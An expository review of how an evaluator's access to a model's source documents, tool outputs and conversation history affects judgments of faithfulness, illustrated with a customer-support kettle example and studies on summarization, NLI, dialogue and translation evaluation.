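# Evaluator access to a model's context and its effect on judgments of faithfulness

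## What faithfulness means and what an evaluator may be shown

Language models often write from material they are given, such as an article to summarise, pages from a search, or a customer's order record. Faithfulness is whether that material supports the model's output, while factuality is whether the output is true, regardless of the material. People confuse the two because they usually coincide, but an output can have either one without the other.

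A model's context is the documents, conversation history and tool outputs (what comes back when a model queries a database or runs a search) that it had when it wrote its output. An evaluator is a person (a rater) or a model (a judge) that rates the output. Evaluators often see less than the model had. The part of the context and output that they see is their view, and it limits what they can check, since nobody can check a sentence against a document they don't have.

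### Supported is not the same as true

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues at Google distinguished faithfulness from factuality in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020). They took 500 BBC articles and five one-sentence summaries of each, four from neural systems and one by the journalist. Three trained raters read every summary beside its article and marked any words that the article did not support. Some of these words misrepresented something in the article, and others added something it never mentioned. In a separate factuality task, raters decided whether each summary that had failed the faithfulness check was true, and they could use Wikipedia and Google Search as well as the article.

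The best system's summaries were faithful 26.9% of the time, and a further 7.8% were unfaithful but true. The BBC journalists' own sentences scored lower on faithfulness, at 23.1%. The dataset uses each article's introductory sentence as the summary, and that sentence often contains facts absent from the rest of the article, so an unfaithful sentence need not be false. The researchers presumed the journalists' sentences were true and did not check them. The systems' rates are now out of date. On a different set of documents, *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) found hallucinations in roughly 6% of the summary sentences written by leading models such as GPT-5.

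An output can also be faithful and false. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, give the example of a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. A model asked where the games took place according to the document is faithful if it answers "Mars" and unfaithful if it answers "Paris", even though Paris is where they were held. Models follow a false source quite readily. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) compared texts that models wrote from factual, fictional and counterfactual data, and found that the judge's faithfulness scores were only 0.049 lower for counterfactual inputs on a five-point scale.

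Usage varies across the literature. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) tests grounding, meaning support from a supplied document, separately but classes it as "factuality". Bang and colleagues use "hallucination" for conflict with either the input or the training data, which no evaluator can look through. In research on models that reason step by step, "faithfulness" often means whether the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its decision, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) explains. Judging that requires access to the model's internals and has little to do with documents.

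*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) treats a sentence as faithful to a source P if an ordinary listener would agree that "According to P, [sentence]". This test does not measure whether the sentence is true or whether P is reliable. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) scores a whole output by splitting it into individually checkable claims and calculating the fraction that the evidence supports. An output with no checkable claims gets no score rather than a perfect one.

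### Three claims about a kettle

Suppose an online shop uses a language model as its support assistant. This resembles the retail task in *τ²-Bench* (2025), a test of customer-service agents. The agent in that task works from a written policy and an order database, and must not make up information that neither the user nor the tools provided.

A shop's returns policy allows customers to return small appliances within 90 days of delivery, used or not. In the conversation, a customer says her new kettle has limescale inside after a week's use. A neighbour took the parcel in while she was away, and she asks when it came and whether she can still return it. An order lookup shows a delivery date of 2 June. The assistant replies: "You can return it within 90 days of delivery, even though you have used it. It was delivered on 9 June. White vinegar also dissolves limescale."

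| Claim | Reply alone | Reply and conversation | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns: 90 days, even if used | Doubtful; generous for a shop | Still doubtful, though "it" is now a kettle | The policy supports it |
| Delivery: 9 June | Plausible; no way to check | Plausible; the customer doesn't know either | The lookup contradicts it |
| Vinegar: dissolves limescale | True | True, and relevant to her complaint | True, but nothing in the context supports it |

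An evaluator who has only the reply gets the faithfulness of these claims nearly backwards. They can confirm only the vinegar claim, which is unfaithful. They are most likely to question the returns claim, which comes straight from the policy. The delivery claim looks fine but could cost the customer money, because counting from 9 June she would think she has until 7 September to return the kettle, when the shop will stop accepting it after 31 August.

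The conversation mostly helps an evaluator understand what a response means. In an example from Rashkin and colleagues, a system answers a question about the musician George Harrison with "he was 25 years old". An evaluator can't check that sentence without the earlier turns, which show who "he" is and which album's release the age refers to. In the kettle example, the conversation shows what "it" means and why limescale came up, but it doesn't contain the evidence on returns and delivery.

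The reply scores one out of three under the fraction-of-claims rule. Ding and colleagues would label the delivery claim "Contradicting" and the vinegar claim "Out-Dependent", meaning that it holds only with outside knowledge. If the assistant had promised a free descaling kit that did not exist, they would label that claim "Fabricated". The vinegar claim is unfaithful on the strict definition, although researchers dispute how much outside knowledge a faithful text may use.

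Faithfulness also differs from answering the question. A reply that gave only the returns rule would be faithful, but it wouldn't tell the customer when her kettle came. *Orbit AI* (2026), an evaluation of a question-answering assistant for businesses, scores correctness separately, based on whether the response contains the expected answer. A response can pass on correctness and still make unsupported claims.

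### Who sees what

The kettle example contains three kinds of context: a source document (the policy), a conversation history and a tool output. A fourth kind, the cited passage, is the part of a source that a model points to when it attaches a reference to a claim. An evaluator may see that passage without the rest of the source.

Users see the conversation and know their own circumstances, but they seldom see tool outputs. In a sample run in *LifeMem* (2026), for example, the agent looks up an order and gets back structured data that the customer doesn't see, with an order number, a customer identifier and an address. The agent files a return and tells the customer so in a sentence or two, and the customer thanks it. If the customer gave a thumbs-up at that point, the rating would be based on the agent's own report of what it did.

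The annotation protocol (the full set of rules for a rating task) determines what crowdworkers and experts see. Experts also bring knowledge of the field. James (2026) notes in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to measuring agreement, that specialised text such as law often needs experts, while pooled labels from non-experts can be reliable on general tasks. But even a retail lawyer who knows the rules on returns would need the order record to know when the kettle arrived.

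It is hard to find out from published papers what raters saw. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, read 284 papers from language-technology conferences in which people evaluated long model outputs. Of the papers that described their raters, 50% used domain experts, 31% used students and 13% used the papers' own authors. Only about half included the instructions that raters received. Mei and colleagues counted a paper as reporting an item if it gave any information on it, so complete reporting is probably even less common. Their 37 questions cover pay, recruitment, sample size and other topics, but none is directly about what source material the raters had.

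Some papers do state what evaluators could see. In *ragR*, Rehman, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a tool for systems that retrieve passages and answer from them. Two raters used a workbook containing the retrieved passages and the statements to check. They could not search the web or use outside knowledge, and their instructions were to judge whether the supplied passages supported each statement, not whether it was true in general. An LLM judge rated the same statements against the same passages.

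With LLM judges the prompt fixes the view, so anyone who has the prompt can read it off:

- The judge in *Averaging Bias* (2026) gets a source document and one sentence of a summary, with orders to mark the sentence unfaithful when in doubt.
- In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) the judge gets a conversation history and two competing replies.
- A prompt in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) supplies a user's request and two answers. It tells the judge to write its own answer first and then correct any inaccuracies, and it mentions no source documents.
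- The judge in *RealCompanion* (2026) sees a reference reply and short extracts from the messages that matter, but not the recent thread or the user's profile. One of its tasks is to record whether a reply asserts a specific detail about the past, "correct or not".

The judge that writes its own answer first can compare the replies only with what it already knows. At best, it checks factuality, and it would accept the vinegar claim.

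### The measures

Many experiments treat an evaluator as a detector that should flag unfaithful claims and leave sound ones alone. Recall is the share of unfaithful claims that it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound claims that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are unfaithful. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. Accuracy is the share of all claims that the evaluator labels correctly. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of sound claims left unflagged, so both kinds of claim count equally even if one is rare.

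The choice of metric can change which evaluator scores higher. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two judges on 1,000 model responses, 83 of which broke a safety rule. Judge A caught 63 of the 83 and wrongly flagged 133 of the other 917. Judge B caught 47 and wrongly flagged 69. B scores higher on accuracy (0.90 against 0.85) and F1 (0.47 against 0.45), but A scores higher on balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75). A judge that flagged nothing would score higher than both on accuracy (0.917), but its balanced accuracy would be 0.5, the same as guessing.

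Collot and colleagues prefer balanced accuracy because evaluators mostly serve to compare models. Judge A flags 19.6% of the responses, more than twice the true rate of 8.3%. But the gap it measures between two models is the true gap multiplied by a constant, recall minus the false-alarm rate, which is about 0.61 for Judge A. A true gap of ten percentage points would show up as about six. (Paired discrimination subtracts the same two rates, measured on faulty and sound versions of the same items.) Someone who has to read every flag by hand might still choose Judge B, since two-thirds of Judge A's flags are false. Balanced accuracy is also the standard score on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of human-labelled datasets for checking claims against documents that *HalluGuard* (2025) and earlier work use.

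All of these need an answer key. Without one, researchers usually report inter-annotator agreement, which measures how much more often raters agree than they would by chance. Cohen's kappa, for two raters, is (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe), where Po is the share of items on which they agree and Pe is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Suppose two raters each pass 90 of 100 claims as faithful. If they labelled at random in those proportions, they would agree on about 82. If they actually agree on 90, kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups of raters. Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and it can be used with missing labels and graded scales. On all three measures, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

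Raw agreement can greatly overstate how well an evaluator performs. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, cites a case with 0.80 raw agreement and a kappa of 0.59. Rehman and colleagues report a larger gap. On 175 statements about a policy brief, their judge matched the human raters' faithfulness labels 93.1% of the time, but kappa was −0.010. They attribute this to imbalanced labels, since nearly every statement was supported and kappa therefore depended on a few cases. That explanation is statistically sound, but the purpose of a faithfulness check is to find unsupported statements, and the judge and the raters seldom agreed on which ones those were.

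Perfect agreement between raters, a kappa of 1, doesn't guarantee that their judgments are correct. Two raters who see only the assistant's reply about the kettle could agree on whether each claim has support and both be wrong, because they can't check the claims against the context.

| Claim | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Label with the whole context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns | Unsupported | Unsupported | Supported |
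| Delivery | Supported | Supported | Unsupported |
| Vinegar | Supported | Supported | Unsupported |

The two raters agree on every claim, so kappa is 1, but they are also wrong on every claim, so recall is zero and the false-alarm rate is 100%. In James's terms, agreement shows reliability, meaning that raters apply a scheme consistently, but does not establish validity, meaning that the scheme measures what it should. Here both raters fell back on what sounds likely, and a third with the same view would probably have done the same.

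## What a rating measures when the context is withheld

### The identical-view argument

Two customers of the kettle shop might both receive the sentence "It was delivered on 9 June". The order lookup shows 9 June for the first customer and 2 June for the second, so the sentence is faithful only in the first case. A rater who sees only the replies reads the same words both times, so they are equally likely to flag either one, however expert, careless, trusting or suspicious they are.

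Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, a paper on automated judges of customer-service agents, builds a measure on this. Each faulty item x has a sound version x₀, and V(x) is the evaluator's view of x. Paired discrimination is the average, over all such pairs, of

Δ = P(flag | V(x)) − P(flag | V(x₀))

A perfect evaluator scores 1, and one that flags everything or nothing scores 0. If V(x) = V(x₀), the two probabilities are equal, so the expected Δ is zero however capable the evaluator is. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, reach the same conclusion from the data-processing inequality, a result in information theory which states that processing can't recover information the input doesn't carry. A stronger model, longer reasoning or a vote among several judges can't raise the expected Δ, because each only processes the same input further.

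Suppose 10 of 100 claims are unfaithful, and a rater without the sources rejects 20% of the claims at random. On average the rater "catches" 2 of the 10 and rejects 18 of the other 90. Recall is 20%, but so is the false-alarm rate, and the rater has detected nothing. A stricter rater gets higher recall and still detects nothing:

| Share rejected at random | Unfaithful claims caught (of 10) | Sound claims rejected (of 90) | Accuracy | Δ |
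|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 90% | 0 |
| 20% | 2 | 18 | 74% | 0 |
| 60% | 6 | 54 | 42% | 0 |
| 100% | 10 | 90 | 10% | 0 |

Ratings like these can't rank models by faithfulness either. Collot and colleagues' multiplier, recall minus the false-alarm rate, is zero here, so a model with 5% unfaithful claims and a model with 40% would get the same score on average. If their average scores do differ, the ratings are measuring something other than faithfulness.

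Subtracting an overall false-alarm rate isn't enough to reveal this, because evaluators distrust some subjects more than others. Suppose 8 of the 10 unfaithful claims concern delivery dates, as do 20 of the 90 sound ones, and a rater flags every date and nothing else. Recall is 80% and the false-alarm rate is 22%, which looks like skill. Knowing that dates often go wrong is useful, but this rater can't tell a right date from a wrong one. Pairing each wrong date with its correct version shows this, because the rater flags both. In Mohammadi's tests, a judge that read only final replies reached 76% recall on one type of fault, but it flagged the fault-free versions just as often.

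The argument doesn't cover evaluators who can look things up, such as a judge with access to the order database. Nor does a Δ of zero prove that the views were identical. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), eight judge designs assessed AI-written clinical notes against clean versions of the same notes, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. They scored 0.792 to 0.944 on added or altered content but 0.500 to 0.634 on omissions, even though leaving out a fact changes the note.

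### Clues in the output itself

Most faulty outputs differ visibly from their sound versions, but an evaluator without the context can't always detect the fault from the output alone. "Delivered on 9 June" looks no more suspicious than "delivered on 2 June", whereas "delivered on 31 June" is clearly wrong because June has 30 days. The evaluator may also notice that an output contradicts itself or something they already know.

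Researchers met this problem earlier in natural language inference, which has much the same structure as a faithfulness check. A system reads a premise and a hypothesis, then decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a model on the hypotheses alone. If the task depended on the premise, the model should have done no better than always guessing the most common label. It beat that baseline on six of ten datasets. On the largest, SNLI, it scored 69.0%, compared with 34.3% for the baseline. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) used a simple text classifier that also saw only the hypotheses. It scored about 67% on SNLI and 53% on MultiNLI, a similar dataset.

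The clues came from how people made the data. SNLI's crowdworkers read a photo caption and wrote one sentence to fit each label, and they fell into habits. Gururangan and colleagues found that negation and vague wording went with particular labels. On four other datasets, Poliak's model did no better than the baseline. One of these, DPR, took sentences such as "People raise dogs because they are obedient" and replaced the pronoun with either the right noun or the wrong one. A person could often pick the right version by common sense, but there were no habits of wording for the model to exploit, and it scored 49.95%, the same as the baseline.

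Poliak and colleagues recommended reporting a hypothesis-only score as a baseline. The equivalent for faithfulness is a claim-only baseline, the score an evaluator gets without the context. Only the gain over that baseline can come from reading the context.

Some hallucination benchmarks have the same weakness as SNLI. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) built a crude detector that uses only the similarity in wording between hallucinated and reference answers. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random hallucinated answer above a random sound one, was 0.98 on HaluEval, whose answer pairs ChatGPT generated. It was about 0.50, the same as guessing, on RAGTruth, where models answered freely from retrieved passages and experts marked the errors afterwards. This suggests that a high score on HaluEval is weak evidence that a detector checks anything, although the crude detector isn't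 a true claim-only baseline because it uses the reference answer.

Length is another clue. In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), simple rules based on answer length rivalled elaborate hallucination detectors. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reports that one model's hallucination rate rose from 0.27 in the shortest fifth of its responses to 0.85 in the longest fifth. A long response has more room for errors, so a judge could appear to detect hallucinations just by rating long responses lower.

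Kumar and colleagues ran the claim-only control on LLM judges. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 the same 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, once alone and once with the source document. Balanced accuracy was 0.565 to 0.587 without the document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. Recall therefore exceeded the false-alarm rate by 13 to 17 percentage points without the document and by 55 to 59 with it. So the claims alone give a judge some information about whether they are faithful, but not much. The most expensive judge costs 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, yet the three judges' scores without the document differed by at most 0.022. Kumar and colleagues note that three judges can't establish a ceiling on accuracy without the document. A model with more factual knowledge might well do better on claims about public facts, though not on claims about a private order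 record.

The effect of adding the source also depended on where the evidence of an error was. Before scoring, Kumar and colleagues coded 49 categories of error by how much of the evidence was missing from the output. Adding the source lowered recall by 0.10 on average when the output contained all of the evidence, and raised it by 0.21 when the output contained none. To help the judge that had no source, they also added a check for self-contradiction. On RAGTruth this cut its recall from 0.648 to 0.299, because the wrong answers were self-consistent even though they contradicted their sources.

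An evaluator's own knowledge is a clue to factuality, so it is only an indirect clue to faithfulness, and it can mislead. Without the supporting text, the judge flagged 20% of correct answers to HaluEval's questions when it saw only the answer and 54% when it also saw the question. With the supporting text, it flagged 15%. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the question led the judge to come up with its own answer and grade against that, although the two prompts also differed in wording. In *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), judges favoured their own knowledge over a reference answer that contradicted it. The problem nearly vanished when the researchers substituted a reference that matched the judge's knowledge.

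### The same raters with and without the article

People can hold on to a prior opinion in much the same way. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) compared several protocols for rating news summaries while building RoSE, a benchmark of human judgments. They used 100 CNN and Daily Mail articles, each summarized by 12 systems. Each summary received three ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, from a single pool of crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test.

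Under the Prior protocol, the workers saw no article. They had to imagine that the text summarised a longer news article and rate how good the summary was. Under Ref-free, they had the article and rated how well the summary captured its key points, considering whether it contained "all and only the important aspects".

Raters judged general quality under Prior and coverage under Ref-free, not faithfulness, so the results can't show how well they spot unsupported claims. The article made surprisingly little difference to the ratings, as the systems' average scores under the two protocols correlated at 0.926.

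| | Without the article (Prior) | With the article (Ref-free) |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with length, across systems | 0.833 | 0.875 |
| Correlation with length, across summaries | 0.431 | 0.545 |
| Agreement between raters (alpha) | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Average score, GPT-3 | 3.72 | 3.76 |
| Average score, reference summaries | 2.85 | 2.94 |

The last two rows come from a second round, where workers rated four systems and the dataset's reference summaries. They ranked all five in the same order under both protocols, with GPT-3 first and the references last. In the main round, the correlation between protocols was lower for individual summaries, at 0.526. Some of that drop is probably noise, since each score comes from three raters who didn't agree much.

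Some link between length and coverage is reasonable, since a longer summary can cover more key points. But Ref-free scores correlated at −0.247 with ratings of how closely each summary's content matched the reference, which should have measured something similar. The references may partly explain this, as they average only 55 words and every system wrote more than that. A preference for length would still make faithfulness ratings less reliable if longer outputs contain more unsupported claims.

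Raters agreed more without the article. One plausible reason is that raters with nothing to check rely on shared tastes, while raters with the article can disagree about which points matter and may read with different amounts of care. Withholding material can also lower agreement. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three LLM judges marked Thai bar-exam essays. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.77 with all the materials, 0.57 without the grading regulation and 0.47 without the model answer. Human examiners with all the materials reached 0.36, lower than the judges in any of these conditions.

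Liu and colleagues also looked at four raters who had each scored around 20 examples. A rater's scores with the article correlated more strongly with their own scores without it (0.404) than with other raters' scores with it (0.188). Four raters is a very small sample, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but it fits the system-level result. Raters who are given the document may not base their ratings on it, particularly if the question is broad enough to answer from a general impression.

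Evaluators can judge some qualities of a summary without seeing the source document. Kroll and Kraus (2024), in *Optimizing the role of human evaluation in LLM-based spoken document summarization systems*, advise using LLM judges without a reference only for qualities such as repetition, grammar and organisation. They treat whether the input supports everything in the summary as a separate criterion, for which they recommend mainly human raters with a reference summary.

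### Accepting or rejecting what cannot be checked

Evaluators usually have to label a claim even when they can't check it, and the direction of their errors depends on which label they default to. If they accept whatever looks reasonable, they miss unfaithful claims and make the model seem more faithful than it is. Evaluators who reject whatever has no visible support catch most of the unfaithful claims, but they also label many faithful ones as unfaithful.

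Kumar and colleagues describe a case of default acceptance from RAGTruth. A user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. One of the retrieved passages gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot, but the assistant replied that it couldn't tell from the passages. A judge that saw only this answer passed it in all three runs. The answer is fluent and declines to guess, as a careful assistant should when information is missing. The judge flagged the answer once it had the passages.

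Without the article, their judge flagged most sentences in news summaries whether or not they were faulty, including 93% of faulty sentences and 80% of correct ones. With the article, it flagged only 31% of correct sentences. Recall, the share of faulty sentences flagged, also fell slightly, so anyone who looked only at recall would conclude that the article had made the judge worse. The setup encouraged flagging to some extent, because the prompt named the kinds of error to look for and a sentence counted as flagged if any one of three runs flagged it.

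For medical questions, access to the context mainly reduced missed hallucinations, whereas for the news summaries it reduced false alarms. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MedHallu*, assembled 10,000 question-answer pairs, with hallucinated answers chosen for their ability to fool language models. Across general-purpose models other than GPT-4o, average F1 was 0.533 without the relevant medical text and 0.784 with it. Flagging every answer in an evenly split set would score 0.667. Llama 3.1 8B's precision barely changed, from 0.791 to 0.775, while its F1 rose from 0.522 to 0.797. Those figures imply that its recall rose from about 39% to 82%, so without the text it had missed most of the hallucinated answers.

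Instructions can set the judge's default. The when-in-doubt rule in *Averaging Bias* makes rejection the default, while Mohammadi told the replies-only judge not to treat unseen steps as evidence of failure. Two teams could give the same judge the same outputs and the same limited context, yet report very different faithfulness rates because of one line in the prompt. Without such a line, the default is hard to predict. The average mark GPT-5.4 Pro gave the Thai essays rose by 0.87 points when it wasn't shown the grading regulation, and crowdworkers who rate chat replies without the earlier conversation also tend to be lenient.

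A "cannot verify" option gives evaluators an alternative to guessing. Pandit and colleagues added a "not sure" verdict and found that GPT-4o gave a definite verdict on only 33.9% of items without the medical text, compared with 95.2% with it. Without the text, its F1 was 0.737 when it had to answer and 0.795 when it could choose "not sure", a modest gain given that it declined to judge two-thirds of the items. Llama 3.1 8B hardly used the option. It gave a definite verdict on 98.2% of items without the text, even though it missed most of the hallucinations when it had to choose. Because some evaluators don't recognise what they can't check, the option won't always prevent guessing.

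The "cannot verify" option can't improve discrimination where two views are identical, because an evaluator is as likely to choose it for the faithful version as for the unfaithful one. It does make the record more honest. A rater who saw only the kettle reply could mark all three claims "cannot verify", and whoever ran the evaluation would learn that the rater needed the policy and the order record. They would still have to decide how to count those answers. Counting them as passes or failures brings back one of the two defaults, and dropping them leaves a score based only on the claims the rater felt able to judge.

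## Conversation history and surrounding text

A conversation can clarify what a reply means, and it can also be evidence, because some replies make claims about what the user said earlier. If the kettle assistant had written "As you mentioned, it arrived on 9 June", an evaluator could tell from the order lookup that the date is wrong, but would need the conversation to see that the customer never mentioned a date.

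### Film recommendations with and without the earlier messages

Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024), in *Context Does Matter*, varied how much of a conversation crowdworkers saw before they rated one reply. They used 40 dialogues from ReDial, a dataset in which one person asks for film recommendations and another gives them. A typical dialogue has 10 or 11 short messages. Workers saw the current exchange alone, or with three or seven earlier messages, and the researchers treated seven as the full history. Three workers rated each reply in each condition, and the researchers used the majority label.

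Workers judged relevance by deciding whether the recommended film met the user's stated preference. They rated the reply's usefulness on a three-point scale, and for this rating they also saw the user's next message, which often showed what the user thought of the suggestion.

Workers without the history marked more replies as relevant. Siro and colleagues call this a positivity bias: someone who hasn't seen what the user asked for has no grounds to mark a film down. Agreement between workers also depended on what they saw:

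| Shown with the current exchange | Relevance (kappa) | Usefulness (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Three earlier messages | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Seven earlier messages | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| The user's first request | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| A summary by GPT-4 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| A statement of the user's need by GPT-4 | 0.51 | 0.53 |

More history steadily raised workers' agreement on relevance, but the full history lowered their agreement on usefulness. Siro and colleagues attribute the fall to conflicts between the history and the user's next message. Suppose the recommender suggests a film that the user has already seen, and the user says they'll watch it. This looks like a success to workers who see only the end of the conversation, but those who see all of it have to decide whether repeating a film was useful, and they can reasonably disagree. The lower kappa may reflect a harder question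 rather than worse ratings.

The labels changed far more than the kappas. Labels given with no history matched those given with the full history for 61% of replies on relevance and only 15% on usefulness. Workers choosing at random would have matched about half the time on relevance and a third on usefulness, so the history seems to have shifted the usefulness ratings systematically. A change of workers is unlikely to explain this, because a kappa of 0.56 means that two workers shown the same amount of the conversation gave the same label at least 56% of the time. A team that collected usefulness labels without the history could have reported a respectable kappa of 0.64, even though about 85% of those labels would have differed with the full conversation.

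In a second phase, shown in the last three rows of the table, Siro and colleagues replaced the history with the user's first request, a summary, or a statement of the user's need. They found the first request by searching the opening messages for phrases such as "looking for". GPT-4 wrote the summaries and the statements of need, and the summaries were less than half the length of the dialogue. The first request produced the highest agreement of any condition. The statement of need produced slightly less agreement than no history on relevance and much less on usefulness. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 sometimes misrepresented the order of events or the user's way of speaking, and workers complained that the summaries left out the user's emotions.

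The first-request method suits ReDial because its users tend to want the same thing throughout a conversation. In a support conversation that starts with a return and moves on to a missing refund, the opening message would be a poor basis for judging the later replies.

None of this measures faithfulness, although relevance comes fairly close, since workers had to check a film against what the user had said. The study also has no ground truth because nobody asked the original users whether the suggestions were relevant or useful, so it uses agreement between workers as a proxy for label quality. Siro and colleagues acknowledge that workers who saw the first request may have agreed on labels that weren't the most accurate. With 40 dialogues, the smaller differences in kappa could also be due to chance.

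### Outside raters and the people who held the conversation

Users could supply the missing ground truth, at least on usefulness, but few leave ratings. In *What sentiment analysis can't see* (2026), a study of about 70,000 customer-support conversations, customers rated only 5.55% of them. Instead, researchers often ask outsiders to read the transcript and answer as if they were the user.

*Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues, 2026) tested how consistently outsiders rate recommendation dialogues. The researchers had crowdworkers rate 200 complete ReDial dialogues on 18 qualities, using a five-point scale. For each quality, they estimated how much of the variation in ratings came from real differences between dialogues rather than from noise or differences in how strict the raters were. For a single rating,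 that share ranged from 0.12 for how human the recommender seemed to 0.30 for accuracy and satisfaction. Averaging the ratings of about five people raised the range to 0.41–0.69.

These workers had the whole transcript, so missing messages can't explain the low reliability. Müller and colleagues also found a halo effect, in which ratings of supposedly separate qualities, such as accuracy and trust, mostly followed one overall impression. Raters filling in a long form could likewise give high faithfulness scores to replies they liked. The study had no ratings from the original users for comparison.

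*A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) directly compares participants' judgments with outsiders', though on emotions. Participants in staged customer-service chats reported what they felt, and three outsiders labelled the same messages. Of the messages that either group marked as showing gratitude, 56% were marked only by the outsiders. For desire, the figure was 91%. The researchers suspect that outsiders relied on words such as "thank you" and "want". People often thank a support agent out of politeness, so a rater who takes thanks as a sign of success will probably overrate the agent.

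An evaluator outside the conversation may also not know exactly what the user wanted. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for a simulated user, which is a model with a profile and a full description of the task. Two human annotators rated 990 results. They saw the user's dialogue, the agent's final answer, the titles and addresses of the open browser tabs, and the profile if there was one, but not the original task. An automated judge also gave ratings from outside the conversation. The simulated user's ratings separated successful results from failed ones better than the outside evaluators' ratings did.

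A real user should have a similar advantage in judging whether a reply met their need, but not in judging faithfulness, because the kettle customer couldn't check the delivery date either.

### How much history LLM judges get

Researchers give LLM judges very different amounts of history. The judge in *Drift No More?* (2025) receives the whole conversation, the user's goal and profile, and a reference reply. In *Can Small Language Models Handle Context-Summarized Multi-Turn Customer-Service QA?* (2026), the judge receives a summary of the conversation and scores, among other things, how well each reply continues it. The models being tested are also meant to answer from summaries, so the summary is the right material for a faithfulness check. However, a judge working from the summary can't tell when a reply contradicts something the customer said that the summary omits.

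A longer history can also be harder to judge. *Learning an Efficient Multi-Turn Dialogue Evaluator from Multiple LLM Judges* (2025) reports that judge models designed for single exchanges perform notably worse on longer dialogues. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025) cites research in which evaluations got worse once conversations exceeded a model's typical context window. Newer models may handle long conversations better.

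Instructions on how to read the conversation history can help a judge. *Amulet* (2025) used prompts that told the judge to consider the purpose of each message, such as asking or answering, or whether the replies followed basic principles of conversation. These prompts made GPT-4o more accurate at predicting which of two replies people preferred.

Human preferences are a weak test of whether a judge has used the history, because a person may prefer a reply for its style. *RankJudge* (2026) uses known errors instead. Its 21 judges compare two conversations about the same reference material, one of which contains a single flawed reply. They pick the better conversation, locate the flawed reply and name the type of flaw. Running the same judges with the earlier rounds removed would show how much of their accuracy depends on the history.

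### Translations rated by the sentence and by the document

A closer parallel to faithfulness is adequacy in translation research, which is how well a translation expresses the meaning of the source text. Raters who see the source sentence can still miss errors that they could detect only by reading the surrounding sentences.

In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018), Microsoft researchers announced that their system had matched human translators. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores for human and machine translations. Bilingual crowdworkers scored the sentences in random order, without seeing the rest of the article.

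Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, had professional translators compare the same human and machine translations. Four judged adequacy with the Chinese source in view, and another four judged fluency from the English alone. Each saw single sentences and 55 whole articles, and chose the better translation or declared a tie.

| | Preferred machine | Tie | Preferred human |
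|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy, single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Adequacy, whole articles | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| Fluency, single sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Fluency, whole articles | 22% | 29% | 50% |

Raters had no statistically significant preference between the human and machine translations when they judged the adequacy of single sentences, but they significantly preferred the human translation when they judged whole articles. One article was about an app that the human translator consistently called "WeChat Move the Car". The machine translation used "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move" in different places, and a rater who sees only one sentence can't tell that the name changes.

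The surrounding text explains this reversal better than the greater length of an article does. The sentence ratings leaned towards the machine, if anything, so adding up small differences in quality over a whole article would have strengthened that lean.

The extra context changed which translation came out ahead, but agreement on adequacy barely changed, with a kappa of 0.14 for sentences and 0.13 for articles. Measuring agreement alone, as in the film study, would not have shown the effect of context. The raters were attentive, missing only 6 of 168 nonsense items planted as a check. Läubli and colleagues had to assume that the human translations were better, so they had no independent ground truth either.

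*Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) also challenged the parity claim. Five evaluators, two of them professional translators, ranked the human, Microsoft and Google translations of 503 sentences from 49 articles. They worked through each article in order and could see the neighbouring sentences. The study provides less evidence about the effect of context because it had no comparison condition with isolated sentences.

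Toral and colleagues found another problem with the original test. About half of its Chinese sentences had been translated from English, and translated text tends to be simpler. Evaluators ranked the human translation significantly higher than Microsoft's for articles first written in Chinese, but there was no significant difference for the others. Microsoft's own ratings of isolated sentences also significantly favoured the human translation once Toral and colleagues kept only the sentences first written in Chinese. The choice of articles therefore explains some of the apparent parity, but not the gap that Läubli and colleagues found, because all their articles were originally Chinese.

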